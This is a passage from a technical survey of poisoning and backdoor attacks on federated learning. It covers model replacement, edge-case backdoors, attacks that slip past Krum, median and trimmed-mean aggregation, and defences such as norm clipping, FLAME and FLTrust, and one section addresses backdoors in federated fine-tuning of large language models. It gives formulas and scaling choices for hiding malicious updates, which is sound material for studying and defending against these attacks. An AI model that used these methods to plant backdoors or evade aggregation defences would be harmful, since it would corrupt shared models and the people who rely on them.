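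*PoiCGAN* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) builds label flipping into the generator. Suppose the source class is "bird's nest" and the target is "rust", two of the faults in a collection of power-line photographs. The attacker trains the discriminator to accept real pictures of nests labelled "rust". Because the generator is trained to produce images the discriminator accepts, it learns to produce pictures of nests when given the label "rust". Its output is poisoned data that already has the wrong label. The attacker still needs a few real pictures of nests to start with.

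The attack assumes that 40 percent of clients (8 of 20) are malicious and that they train only on poisoned data from round 50 onwards. Across three industrial image datasets, the model labelled an average of 83.97 percent of source-class images as the target class. The abstract presents this figure as the improvement over earlier attacks, but the improvement was 15.6 to 30.8 percentage points. Overall accuracy fell by just under 9 percentage points. Against three defences, the attack succeeded 67 percent of the time on average, compared with 16 to 30 percent for the earlier attacks.

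Some of these percentages are based on few pictures, since the power-line test set has only 146, including 20 of birds' nests. The assumption of 40 percent is also strong. It would mean two hospitals out of five, or 3.4 million of the 8.5 million devices that contributed to Google's Japanese model.

*PCDM* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents an untargeted attack that corrupts the pictures and leaves the labels unchanged. It uses a diffusion model, which generates pictures by removing noise step by step. The attacker trains the model on a client's own data and adds a disturbance to each step, so that the pictures keep the main features of their class but mislead training. The experiments simulated 100 clients, of which 5 to 30 percent were malicious. On non-IID CIFAR-10 data with 30 percent of clients malicious, the attack lowered accuracy from 73.6 to 66.3 percent, while label flipping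 lowered it to 68.8 percent.

The diffusion attack does only slightly more damage, but it is harder to detect. On PCA plots, the label-flipping updates were separate from the honest ones. Updates from an earlier GAN-based attack fell among the honest ones but were suspiciously close together, because the GAN generated images that were too similar. The diffusion attack's updates matched the honest ones in both position and spread.

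Sun and colleagues conclude that the attack can get past advanced robust aggregation, but their results are mixed. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, 30 percent malicious clients reduced accuracy from 66.0 to 55.3 percent under plain averaging, but only from 64.0 to 61.2 percent under LASA, a recent rule that filters updates layer by layer. The attack also needs more computing power than label flipping. Training the generator and producing 3,000 CIFAR-10 pictures took three and a half minutes on an A100, a data-centre chip, though an attacker could train the generator elsewhere and send it to the malicious devices.

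## Model replacement: a backdoor from one client

A client that only poisons its data contributes one share of the average, which honest clients soon outweigh. But FedAvg does not limit an update's size, so a client that writes its own update can make its share far larger. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) calculated how large an update one client needs to replace the global model with its own in a single round. They call this attack model replacement.

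The attacker fully controls one client, for example through malware on a phone, but has no control over the server or the other clients. The attacker wants to plant a backdoor.

### Solving the average for one update

Bagdasaryan and colleagues write the averaging step slightly differently from the formula given earlier. They divide the sum of the updates by n, the total number of clients, instead of m, the number in the round:

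G′ = G + (η/n) · (U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₘ)

Here G is the current global model and G′ is the next one. With this divisor, the global model moves by the full average when η = n/m.

Suppose client m is malicious and wants G′ to equal X, a model with a backdoor. Putting X in place of G′ and solving for the attacker's update gives

Uₘ = (n/η) · (X − G) − (U₁ + … + Uₘ₋₁)

The attacker doesn't know the honest updates in the last bracket. Near convergence, however, the model has already learned what most clients have in common. The honest updates mainly reflect the peculiarities of each client's data, and they roughly cancel. Leaving them out gives

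Uₘ ≈ (n/η) · (X − G)

The attacker therefore trains X, subtracts the current model and multiplies the difference by n/η.

For example, suppose a keyboard model is reduced to one number, the score for suggesting "Google" after "buy new phone from". There are 100 clients, 10 of them take part in each round, and η = 1, so n/η = 100. The score is 2.0, the attacker wants 5.0, and the nine honest updates sum to 0.9. If the attacker sends the difference of 3.0 without scaling it, the new score is 2.0 + 3.9/100 = 2.039. If the attacker multiplies the difference by n/η and sends 300, the new score is 2.0 + 300.9/100 = 5.009.

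Early in training, honest updates are larger and tend to point in the same direction, because the model is still learning patterns common to all clients. If each of the nine honest updates were −10, the attacker's 300 would raise the score only to 4.1, and ten honest updates of that size would lower it by another 1.0 in the next round. In the experiments, backdoors planted in the first rounds soon disappeared, while those planted after round 1,000 of 10,000 tended to last. This helps an attacker, since many federated models keep training after they go into use.

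An attacker who doesn't know n or η can raise the factor from round to round and test each new global model for the backdoor. A factor below n/η moves the model only part of the way to X, but this was often enough to implant the backdoor. A factor above n/η did not ruin the model's accuracy on its main task.

Bhagoji and colleagues published a similar attack a few months later in *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (2018), and papers since then usually cite the two together as the origin of model poisoning. Bagdasaryan and colleagues regard Bhagoji's attack as a modification of their own algorithm. They say it changes the label of one randomly chosen image and needs the attacker to take part in every round.

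### Backdoors in ordinary inputs

A backdoor triggered by a white square works only if somebody adds the square to each picture. A semantic backdoor is triggered by something that unaltered inputs contain, such as the colour of a car or the beginning of a sentence, so people who know nothing of the attack can activate it. In one of Bagdasaryan and colleagues' examples, an attacker wants cars to read a certain advertisement as a stop sign. Without a backdoor, the attacker might have to alter hundreds of billboards.

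Their first experiment trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, ten in each round. The attacker wanted the model to label certain cars as birds: green cars (30 pictures), cars with racing stripes (21) or cars in front of vertically striped walls (12). Only the attacker had pictures with the chosen feature. The malicious client mixed 20 of them into each batch of 64 so that the model would still recognise other cars. It began training at half the honest clients' learning rate to keep X close to the global model.

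The second experiment trained a next-word model with 10 million parameters on posts by 83,293 Reddit users, 100 of whom took part in each round. The attacker chose a sentence such as "pasta from Astoria is delicious" and wanted the model to suggest the last word to anyone who typed the rest. The malicious client put this sentence at the end of its training sequences and measured the training error only on the last word.

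In both experiments, one malicious client taking part in one round raised backdoor accuracy, the share of trigger inputs that get the attacker's answer, to almost 100 percent in the next global model without reducing accuracy on the main task. Data poisoning by a single client in a single round failed. The model-replacement backdoor then faded at a rate that depended on the trigger. Striped walls worked better than green cars, perhaps because honest clients had pictures more like the green cars. Even a weak word backdoor remained effective for more than 20 rounds. One update could also plant ten backdoor sentences, with at least 90 percent accuracy on each.

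An attacker with several clients gets more chances to insert the backdoor. On CIFAR-10, model replacement with 1 percent of clients under the attacker's control was as effective as data poisoning with 20 percent. On Reddit, model replacement needed 8 of about 80,000 clients to reach an average backdoor accuracy of 50 percent over 100 rounds. Data poisoning needed 400 clients to do the same according to the paper's introduction, but 2.5 percent, or about 2,000, according to its results section.

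Together, eight clients among 83,293 would be selected only about once in 100 rounds on average, so the 50 percent probably depends on a single backdoor surviving for a long time. The design of the word model helps the backdoor survive, because about 94 percent of the model's parameters are in the table that gives each word its own row, and honest clients seldom change the rows for a rare trigger.

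### Hiding a large update

An update multiplied by 100 is conspicuous if the server can see it. Secure aggregation would hide it, but Bagdasaryan and colleagues wanted to show that inspection would not stop the attack either. In their constrain-and-scale method, the attacker trains X to minimise

L = α · L_class + (1 − α) · L_ano

L_class is the model's error on a mixture of ordinary and backdoor examples. L_ano measures how abnormal the model is by the server's detection criteria, such as distance from the global model, and α sets the balance between the two. The attacker then scales up the difference from the global model as before. The method assumes that the attacker knows how the detector works.

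If the server checks only the length of an update, a simpler method called train-and-scale works better. The attacker trains X without the extra term, then multiplies the difference X − G by the largest factor that the limit S allows, γ = S / ‖X − G‖. For example, if the difference has length 0.5 and the limit is 15, the factor is 30. With n/η = 100, this moves the global model 30 percent of the way to X. Several malicious clients can also divide the scaling among themselves. When five of the 100 clients in a round were malicious, the backdoor reached 50 percent accuracy and their updates looked normal.

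Testing each client's model for accuracy would not reliably expose the attacker, because with non-IID data some honest models are also poor. In 100 late rounds of CIFAR-10 training, 28 of the 100 clients sent at least one model that was only 10 percent accurate, no better than guessing.

The choice of trigger also affects the size of the update. For "pasta from Astoria is delicious", the attacker's update had a length of 53.3. Replacing "is" with "tastes" halved this to 26.7. Reddit users had written "is" 8.6 million times and "tastes" only 11,000 times, so the model had much less to unlearn.

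### The dispute over norm clipping

Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, tested the attack under conditions they considered more realistic. They used handwritten digits from 3,383 people, about 100 from each, with 30 clients in each round. The attacker wanted the model to classify 7s written by certain people as 1s. Honest clients could hold those 7s with correct labels, which would help counteract the attack. With 30 target writers, the attack weakened when fewer than 1 percent of clients were malicious.

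They then added norm clipping. With a limit M, the server computes

U / max(1, ‖U‖/M)

for each update U. Updates shorter than M stay as they are, and longer ones shrink to length M. In the keyboard example, a limit of 3 would cut the attacker's 300 to 3 and leave the score at 2.039, as if the attacker had never scaled the update.

In most rounds, at least 90 percent of honest updates had a length below 2. A limit of 3 therefore had almost no effect on accuracy on the main task, and it suppressed the backdoor even though an attacker who knew the limit took part in every round. A limit of 5 was not enough by itself, but adding a little random noise to the model weakened the backdoor further. Sun and colleagues call this "weak" differential privacy because privacy would require more noise.

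Bagdasaryan and colleagues had also tried clipping and noise, with a less favourable result. On the Reddit model, with 1,000 clients in each round, a clipping limit of 15 blocked five of ten trigger sentences. Some of the others still worked well if 5 percent of the clients in the round were malicious, and settings strict enough to stop the attack greatly reduced the model's accuracy. The different tasks may explain the disagreement, since honest clients could correct a misread 7 but few would ever write about pasta from Astoria.

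In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) used such rare inputs to respond to Sun and colleagues. An edge-case backdoor uses inputs that each have a probability of at most p under the clients' data distribution, where p is small but not zero. Wang and colleagues labelled photographs of Southwest Airlines planes as trucks, 7s from old Swedish church records as 1s, and positive tweets about the film director Yorgos Lanthimos as negative. Because honest updates do little to remove such a backdoor, the attacker can plant it gradually with small updates.

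The simplest version of the attack poisons only the data, using a mix of rare and ordinary examples. A stronger version uses projected gradient descent. The malicious client trains as usual, but whenever its model is further than δ from the global model, it moves the model back to the nearest point within δ. If δ is below the clipping limit, clipping leaves the update unchanged. A third version adds model replacement, with δ small enough that the scaled update also stays within the limit.

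Wang and colleagues planted edge-case backdoors in five tasks, with between 200 and 80,000 clients, and found that an attacker needed to control 0.5 to 1 percent of the clients. They tested defences on three of the tasks, with one malicious client in every tenth round. Attacks that used projected gradient descent got past clipping, weak noise and three robust aggregation rules once the researchers had tuned δ. Attacks that only poisoned data also got past clipping, although data poisoning had failed in most earlier backdoor experiments.

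Stronger noise stopped the backdoor but lowered accuracy, most of all on Southwest planes. Krum, a rule that keeps only the update closest to its neighbours, blocked the attack that used poisoned data alone, but it also never selected an update from any of the ten honest clients that had correctly labelled Southwest pictures.

Wang and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect such backdoors. An adversarial example is an input with a small alteration, of size at most ε, that makes a model misclassify it. Suppose that k rare inputs all have such an alteration. Under certain conditions, there is then a change to the weights of a single layer, no larger than

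ε · √k / ρ

that makes the model misclassify all k inputs without any alteration and leaves its answers on the ordinary data unchanged. The new weights give each rare input the output that the old weights gave its altered version. The number ρ is the smallest singular value of the matrix of the layer's activations, and it is close to zero if some inputs look to the layer like combinations of others. The theorem shows that a backdoored model exists near the clean one. It doesn't show that an attacker can get there through averaging against honest clients.

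The attack weakened when the researchers gave honest clients some of the rare examples with correct labels, though it was still fairly strong when honest clients held half of these examples. The two papers therefore mostly tested different situations. In *BackFed*, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) later ran both kinds of attack in one benchmark, with 10 percent of clients malicious. In the one-round attack, all malicious clients took part in the same round and scaled up their updates. In the repeated attack, they poisoned their training whenever the server selected them during 300 rounds. The table gives success rates averaged over the last 30 rounds of the attack.

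| Attack | Data | Plain averaging | Norm clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| One round, scaled, pixel pattern | CIFAR-10 | 99.4% | 0.0% |
| One round, scaled, pixel pattern | Handwriting | 87.6% | 0.5% |
| Repeated, rare inputs | CIFAR-10 | 46.6% | 46.8% |
| Repeated, rare inputs | Handwriting | 91.6% | 93.8% |

Sun and colleagues found that clipping removes the advantage of a single very large update. However, it has almost no effect on a patient attacker who uses rare inputs and sends updates of ordinary size.

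### How long a backdoor lasts

After the attacker stops, honest updates gradually weaken the backdoor. Researchers call the time this takes the backdoor's lifespan, but measure it differently. *SDBA* (2024) counts from the first poisoned round to the last round in which backdoor accuracy exceeds a threshold, so its measure includes the attack period. Dao and colleagues count only rounds after the attack has ended, use a threshold of 50 percent, and stop after 300 rounds.

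*Neurotoxin* (2022) made backdoors last longer by placing them in parameters that honest clients rarely change. Two later attacks last even longer. In *SPA* (2025), three malicious clients attacked for 100 rounds, and with no defence the backdoor kept a success rate above 90 percent for more than 900 rounds afterwards. *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) reports a backdoor that stayed effective for over 1,000 rounds after the malicious clients had left, even though the server used the FLAME defence. Under the same conditions, Neurotoxin's backdoor gradually faded.

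These results for new attacks come from the papers that introduced them. Dao and colleagues compared older attacks under the same conditions. With plain averaging on CIFAR-10, a backdoor triggered by an ordinary pixel pattern lasted 263 rounds. A3FL and IBA, which adapt the trigger to the model, lasted until the experiment ended. On handwriting data, the pixel-pattern backdoor lasted 48 rounds, A3FL 40 and the rare-input backdoor 198, while IBA again lasted until the end.

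The benchmark results also suggest caution in interpreting long backdoor lifespans. Neurotoxin was less effective when malicious clients had different training data, because they chose different parameters and interfered more with honest training. On CIFAR-10, optimised triggers fooled the model up to 60 percent of the time before any poisoning began, so part of their apparent durability is an ordinary weakness of the model. A small server step size makes a backdoor slower to plant but also slower to fade, and Dao and colleagues recommend a value between 0.4 and 0.6.

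How persistent a backdoor appears can depend heavily on the miss rate chosen as the threshold. In *STAIN-FL*, Kaur, Mohan and colleagues (2026) simulated four agencies training a detector of crimes and accidents in surveillance video. One malicious agency labelled incidents in poor light as normal and confined its update to the parameters that had changed least. When it attacked intermittently and updates were combined by plain averaging, the detector's peak miss rate on poorly lit incidents averaged 56.7 percent. After the attack ended, the detector missed at least half of these incidents in only two or three of about 900 rounds, but at least a quarter in 293 to 387 rounds, depending on the settings.

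According to the abstract, the backdoor stays above the 25 percent threshold for an average of 336 rounds, but this figure counts scattered rounds rather than one unbroken period. A detector that had not been attacked would probably also miss some incidents in poor light, so a rate of 25 percent is weak evidence that a backdoor is still there.

### Fine-tuned language models

In federated learning of large language models, clients usually fine-tune a model that has already learned language from other data. They often use LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of added ones. For LLaMA2-7B, this can mean training about 17 million parameters instead of 6.7 billion. The clients send updates only for the added parameters, and the server averages them as before.

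In *FedGraph*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested five backdoor attacks on three models of this size, with ten clients, up to four of them malicious. Under plain averaging, the attacks made LLaMA give the attacker's chosen negative answers in 44 to 92 percent of cases when the trigger was present. Malicious updates resembled each other more than honest ones did, and a defence that looks for this resemblance reduced the figure to zero. A lone attacker might be harder to detect this way because there would be no other malicious updates to compare with.

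However, the models in these tests may not have been working properly. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and a working model of this size usually scores below about 20 on ordinary prose. Chen and colleagues report perplexities of over 255,000 under plain averaging and 353 with their defence.

Scaling still matters in this setting. Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026), in *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, studied ten honest clients, some or all of which had unknowingly collected poisoned examples from public sources. The backdoor worked 93 to 99.5 percent of the time when poisoned examples made up 10 percent of the training data and were spread across all ten clients, but less than 1 percent of the time when only one client had them. That client sent an unscaled update, which averaging diluted as it dilutes the effect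 of a flipped label.

In both studies the poisoning continued throughout training, so they don't show how long such a backdoor would last once the attack stopped. Evidence from other settings is mixed. In Neurotoxin's experiments, GPT-2, an early language model, kept a backdoor much better than a smaller model did after the attack stopped. Outside federated learning, *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) reports that typical backdoors lost 50 to 70 percent of their effectiveness after several rounds of clean fine-tuning. It also introduces P-Trojan, an attack designed to survive such fine-tuning.

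## Attacks built to pass robust aggregation

Norm clipping limits the length of an update but not its direction. Most other robust aggregation rules compare updates and discount outliers. They rely on the Byzantine assumption that up to a certain number of clients may send anything and may collude, while the rest follow the procedure. A Byzantine-robust rule should still produce a usable model under these conditions.

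### Krum, median and trimmed mean

Suppose five clients send updates for one parameter. Four are honest and send 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4, which average 1.1. The fifth is malicious and sends −10. The plain average of all five is −1.12, so the parameter moves in the wrong direction.

The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value for each parameter separately, here 1.0. For each parameter, the trimmed mean removes the β largest and β smallest values and averages the rest, where β should be at least the number of malicious clients. With β = 1, it removes −10 and 1.4 and again gives 1.0.

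Krum compares whole updates. If m clients report and up to c of them may be malicious, Krum scores each update by summing its squared distances to the m − c − 2 nearest others, then keeps only the update with the lowest score. In the example, each score uses the two nearest updates. The updates 1.0 and 1.2 each score 0.08, while 0.8 and 1.4 each score 0.20 and −10 scores about 238, so Krum picks 1.0 or 1.2. A variant called Multi-Krum selects several updates this way and averages them.

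The median and the trimmed mean are only 0.1 below the honest average. But the attacker would cause the same error by sending 0.7 instead of −10, because either value ranks lowest. The error also grows with the number of attackers. If two malicious clients send low values alongside the same four honest clients, both rules give 0.9 (with β = 2), and with three malicious clients they give 0.8.

Neither rule can produce a value outside the range of the honest updates, but that range may include both positive and negative values. For example, honest updates of −0.2, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4 average 0.15. If two malicious clients each send −0.3, both rules return −0.05, and the parameter falls when it should rise. An attacker can do this to every parameter in every round.

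### Pushing each parameter backwards

Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, turned this weakness into an untargeted attack. In each round, the attacker chooses the models of the c malicious clients to maximise

sᵀ(w − w′)

Here w is the global model that the aggregation rule would produce if every client were honest, and w′ is the model it produces under attack. The list s contains +1 for each parameter that would have risen without the attack and −1 for each that would have fallen. The product therefore adds up how far the attack pushes each parameter in the direction opposite to the one it would have taken. The formula uses clients' whole models instead of their updates, which makes no difference to these rules.

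In the best attack on the median and the trimmed mean, every malicious client sends a value below the lowest honest one if a parameter is about to rise, and above the highest if it is about to fall. The attacker keeps these values close to the honest ones to avoid detection. In the example, if the parameter was 0 before the round, the attacker picks numbers between 0.4 and 0.8.

To defeat Krum, the attacker needs it to select one malicious model. The attacker builds this model by starting from the previous global model and shifting every parameter by the same amount, λ, against its expected direction. The other malicious clients send near-copies so that the model has close neighbours. With 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, Krum compares each model with its 78 nearest neighbours. Nineteen of these can be copies, so the malicious model has to be reasonably close to only 59 of the 80 honest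 ones. The attacker simulates Krum and halves λ until the simulation selects the malicious model.

This version assumes the attacker knows all the honest clients' models. With partial knowledge, the attacker sees only the models that the malicious clients would have sent if they had trained honestly. Averaging these models gives an estimate of s, which was right for 76 percent of the parameters in one test with 100 clients. Against the median and trimmed mean, the attacker also uses these models to estimate the mean and standard deviation, then sends values three to four standard deviations from the mean. In the example, where the standard deviation is about 0.22, those values are between 0.22 and 0.44.

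Fang and colleagues tested the attacks with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, and told the server how many were malicious. The table gives the share of test images that neural networks misclassified. The tissue images come from patients with colorectal cancer and fall into eight classes.

| Images | Rule | No attack | Label flipping | Partial knowledge | Full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
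| Digits | Krum | 11% | 10% | 75% | 77% |
| Digits | Trimmed mean | 6% | 7% | 14% | 23% |
| Digits | Median | 6% | 16% | 28% | 32% |
| Tissue | Krum | 29% | 43% | 73% | 81% |
| Tissue | Trimmed mean | 17% | 37% | 69% | 69% |
| Tissue | Median | 17% | 17% | 57% | 63% |

Krum usually fared worst, probably because it takes the entire model from one client. The attacks became effective once 10 to 15 percent of clients were malicious. The error on the training data kept falling during the attack, without a sudden jump that might have caused the server to return to an earlier model.

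These results do not contradict the mathematical guarantees behind the rules. For the median and the trimmed mean, the guarantee says that the error grows no faster than

c/(m√N) + 1/√(mN)

where N is the number of training examples per client. It omits logarithmic terms and any constant factor, and a factor of 100 can make a model useless without breaking the guarantee. It also requires a strongly convex loss, which has a single minimum and curves upwards in every direction. Neural networks do not have one.

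Keeping the aggregation rule secret helps somewhat, because an attack designed for one rule can do less damage to another. In tests with logistic regression on digits, an attack designed for the trimmed mean raised that rule's error from 12 to 25 percent but left Krum's at 14 percent. The attack designed for Krum raised Krum's error to 70 percent and the trimmed mean's to only 15 percent.

### Staying among the honest updates

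Two years later, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021), in *Manipulating the Byzantine*, described two attacks that do not depend on the rule. Robust rules generally discount updates that are far from the others, so the attacker goes as far from the honest average as an honest client might. All malicious clients send

u = ū + γp

where ū is the average of the honest updates that the attacker knows, p is a harmful direction, and γ is as large as a distance limit allows. The min-max attack uses the limit

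maxᵢ ‖u − Uᵢ‖ ≤ maxᵢ,ⱼ ‖Uᵢ − Uⱼ‖

so that u is no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. The min-sum attack uses

Σᵢ ‖u − Uᵢ‖² ≤ maxᵢ Σⱼ ‖Uᵢ − Uⱼ‖²

which compares u's total squared distance from the honest updates with that of the most outlying honest client. Min-sum usually keeps u closer to the average.

In the five-client example, the widest gap between honest updates is 0.6, so the min-max attack can send a value as low as 0.8, which is 0.6 below the highest update. The limit for min-sum is also 0.8. The median and the trimmed mean then give 1.0, as they did when the attacker sent −10. Krum now selects 0.8, because the malicious update matches an honest one and the zero distance between them lowers both their scores.

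The more parameters a model has, the more an attacker can change one of them without exceeding the usual distance between honest updates. If two honest updates differ by 0.01 in each of a million parameters, the distance between them is 10. An attacker could copy one of them and change a single parameter by 10, and the result would be as close to the original as the other honest update is. Bulyan, another robust rule, tries to prevent this by using Krum to choose a set of updates and then trimming the extreme values of each parameter. A small shift spread over all the parameters can still pass both steps.

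A Little Is Enough (LIE), an attack from 2019, uses small shifts. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, the malicious clients shift each parameter by z standard deviations from the honest mean. They choose z so that they and the honest clients that lie further out form a majority. With 50 clients, 10 of them malicious, z is about 0.25. About 16 of the 40 honest clients should lie beyond that point, and adding the 10 malicious clients gives 26, a majority of the 50. Min-max and min-sum look for the largest shift that can be hidden among the honest updates, which is often much larger than the shift in LIE.

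The next table gives the accuracy loss in percentage points on CIFAR-10, with 10 malicious clients out of 50 and IID data. The attack by Fang and colleagues and the tailored attack by Shejwalkar and Houmansadr use knowledge of both the aggregation rule and the honest updates, while min-max and min-sum use neither.

| Rule | Accuracy without attack | Fang and colleagues | Tailored | Min-max | Min-sum |
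|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 53.5% | 21.8 | 43.6 | 13.7 | 30.2 |
| Multi-Krum | 67.6% | 12.6 | 36.8 | 31.7 | 30.4 |
| Bulyan | 66.9% | 12.3 | 45.6 | 40.6 | 41.1 |
| Trimmed mean | 67.7% | 15.8 | 45.8 | 38.7 | 27.9 |
| Median | 65.5% | 12.9 | 40.9 | 34.1 | 39.5 |

Most of these attacks worked about as well when the attacker did not know the honest clients' updates, because with IID data the malicious clients' own data produce very similar updates. The attack tailored to Krum reduced accuracy to the level of random guessing with only 5 percent of clients malicious.

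The attacker's knowledge of the honest updates mattered more on handwriting data from 3,400 people, which are non-IID. The tailored attack on Krum lowered accuracy by 30.0 points when the attacker knew those updates, but by only 2.9 points when the attacker did not. The min-max attack on Multi-Krum lowered accuracy by 79.5 points with or without that knowledge.

The attacks were also weaker when the server picked only 10 of the 50 clients in each CIFAR-10 round, since some rounds included few malicious clients. The tailored attack's effect on the trimmed mean fell from 45.8 to 14.0 points.

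The choice of direction p can decide whether an attack works. Against Multi-Krum on CIFAR-10, moving each parameter in proportion to its standard deviation lowered accuracy by 36.8 points, while moving opposite to the average update lowered it by 14.2. Against Krum on digits, moving opposite to the average update raised accuracy by 4.7 points. Attackers can choose a direction by testing the attack on a small simulated federation made from their own clients.

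Testing updates before combining them also has weaknesses. Fang and colleagues proposed that the server keep a small set of test examples, compute the global model with and without each client's update, and discard the updates that do the most harm. To counter this, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr have all malicious clients send the same enormous update. Leaving out one malicious client then changes almost nothing, because the aggregation rule removes the others anyway, so honest and malicious clients get nearly the same score.

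On digits, this attack reduced accuracy from 96.1 to 11.9 percent. The drop seems to depend on the server averaging whatever passes the test. Fang and colleagues instead apply a robust rule to whatever passes, which should remove extremely large values.

### Malicious clients that never communicate

In all these attacks, malicious clients pool their information and agree on what to send. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) considers this impractical for large systems. If 20 percent of a million clients were malicious, 200,000 devices would have to exchange messages, and a firewall might notice the traffic. *MPAF* (Cao and Gong, 2022) proposed injecting fake clients instead of compromising genuine ones, but fake clients have to get past any checks on who may join.

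XFED uses malware that works alone on each device. The device first trains its model normally, then shifts it by a distance μ in a harmful direction. The malware cannot see other clients' updates, so it uses the global models it has received to estimate a plausible distance. For each parameter, it takes the median of the past changes between rounds and adds four times their median absolute deviation, a measure of spread that a few extreme values hardly affect. The norm of the resulting vector is μ.

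The more effective version moves each device's model towards zero, in the direction −φ/‖φ‖, where φ is the model after honest training. The server sends every device the same global model at the start of the round, so these directions are nearly the same and the attack is, in effect, coordinated.

With 20 percent of clients malicious, this version lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 26.1 percentage points under the median, 51.2 under the trimmed mean and 21.9 under Multi-Krum. The coordinated attack by Fang and colleagues lowered it by 34.6, 52.4 and 12.6 points, respectively. *PoisonedFL*, an attack with fake clients whose updates stay consistent from round to round, lowered it by 38.2 points under the median. Mouri and colleagues say that XFED beats earlier attacks by substantial margins in almost all cases, which is too strong for the median and the trimmed mean.

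XFED's advantage was much clearer against some newer defences. It reduced accuracy by 67.5 points against FLAME, which groups updates by direction, clips them and adds noise, compared with 28.4 points for min-max. On digits, it broke FLAME and four other defences with only 5 percent of clients malicious. In a simulation with 50,000 clients, of which 500 took part in each round, it reduced FLAME's accuracy from 73 to 5 percent. That test assumed 10,000 malicious devices. Removing the need to communicate makes the attack easier to run, but the attacker still has to get control of that many clients.

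### Which defences hold up

In their 2025 benchmark, Zhang and colleagues compared 17 defences on two image datasets, using IID and non-IID data and two training procedures. All clients took part in every round. The table gives average accuracy under model-poisoning attacks for plain averaging and some of the defences.

| Defence | Digits | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 62.4% | 57.2% |
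| Krum | 58.4% | 60.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 59.1% | 61.8% |
| Median | 72.5% | 68.8% |
| FLAME | 76.6% | 67.4% |
| DnC | 83.3% | 69.8% |
| FLTrust | 92.0% | 72.0% |

On digits, Krum and the trimmed mean did worse than no defence. Much of the problem came from non-IID data. When clients took a single training step per round, the defences' average accuracy on digits under the min-max attack was 87.2 percent with IID data and 27.6 percent with non-IID data. Zhang and colleagues conclude that almost no defence is robust when data are non-IID.

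FLTrust, which needs some clean data on the server, performed best and also held up best against XFED, but its performance depends on the contents of that data. In one of Mouri and colleagues' tests, a more uneven mix of classes in the server's data lowered accuracy from 73.9 to 61.9 percent.

DnC (divide and conquer), which Shejwalkar and Houmansadr proposed alongside their attacks, needs no clean data. It finds the direction in which the updates vary most and removes those that lie furthest along it, since a harmful shift has to show up in some direction. It saves computation by repeating this on random samples of the parameters instead of using all of them at once. In tests on CIFAR-10 that included attacks designed against DnC, the worst attack reduced accuracy by 6.1 points under DnC, compared with 36.8 under the best earlier rule. DnC's guarantee applies only to IID data.

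Krum and the trimmed mean require the number of malicious clients as an input, and Mármol Campos, González-Vidal and colleagues (2025) point out in *FLAegis* that this number is hard to know in practice. Their defence groups clients by the similarity of their updates. If it finds more than one group, it divides the clients into two groups and flags the smaller one. This still requires a majority of clients to be honest.

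*EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this requirement but needs at least two clients known to be honest. It reduces all updates to two dimensions with PCA and keeps those that cluster around the updates from the trusted clients. In a test with 20 clients on CIFAR-10, accuracy under the min-max attack was 80.6 percent with 10 percent of clients malicious and 80.4 percent with 60 percent. With the median, accuracy was 32.6 and 17.2 percent. A group of hospitals might be able to name two members that everyone trusts, but a company training a keyboard model on users' phones would find it harder to identify two trustworthy phones.

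An attacker who knows about EnCAgg can hide a harmful change in the dimensions that the plot leaves out. Against such an attack, EnCAgg kept 97.5 percent accuracy when 10 percent of clients were malicious and 94.7 percent when 60 percent were. But plain averaging kept 95.5 percent accuracy with 10 percent malicious clients, so the result at that level is only weak evidence that the defence works.

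Results are also hard to compare because researchers set up the attacks differently. In the EnCAgg experiments, with 10 percent of clients malicious, LIE reduced the accuracy of plain averaging on CIFAR-10 from 82.0 to 37.1 percent. In the 2025 benchmark, it lowered average accuracy across the defences only from 71.2 to 70.1 percent, and Zhang and colleagues say that LIE needs manual tuning to do more damage.

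All these defences depend on the honest updates arriving. If the network loses 1.2 and 1.4 in the five-client example, the server receives only −10, 0.8 and 1.0. The median and the trimmed mean fall to 0.8, and Krum has 3 − 1 − 2 = 0 neighbours left to compare. Lost updates can also distort the average when every client is honest, as in the keyboard example. Rules for rejecting false updates cannot correct this distortion, because the updates that arrive are all genuine.

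## Poisoning under the conditions of deployed systems

Most of the attacks on robust aggregation needed about a fifth of all clients to be malicious, and Mouri and colleagues (2026) still gave 20 percent as the usual requirement. Some attack papers assume 25 percent. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) points out that for Gboard, which has about a billion installations, an attacker would then have to control 250 million Android phones. The researchers, two of whom worked at Google, therefore measured what untargeted poisoning achieves with far fewer malicious clients.

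### Two plausible attackers

A threat model can describe an attacker by objective, knowledge and capability. The objective specifies whether the attacker wants to disrupt the service or evade detection, cause errors on all inputs or only some, and produce a particular wrong answer or any wrong answer.

Attackers differ in knowledge and capability. In terms of knowledge, an attacker either sees the global model during training (whitebox) or doesn't (nobox), and Shejwalkar and colleagues assume the attacker never sees the honest clients' data. In terms of capability, an attacker can change either the updates or only the data on a device, and can act either repeatedly during training (online) or once before training starts (offline).

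An attack can poison the model or the data, be whitebox or nobox, and run online or offline. The researchers rule out six of these eight combinations. Anyone who controls the training program on a phone can read the model it receives, so model poisoning without seeing the model cannot occur. An attacker with that much control would send false updates throughout training and has no reason to settle for poisoning data or acting only once. An attacker who can't see the model has nothing to adapt to and so would gain little by changing the poisoned data during training.

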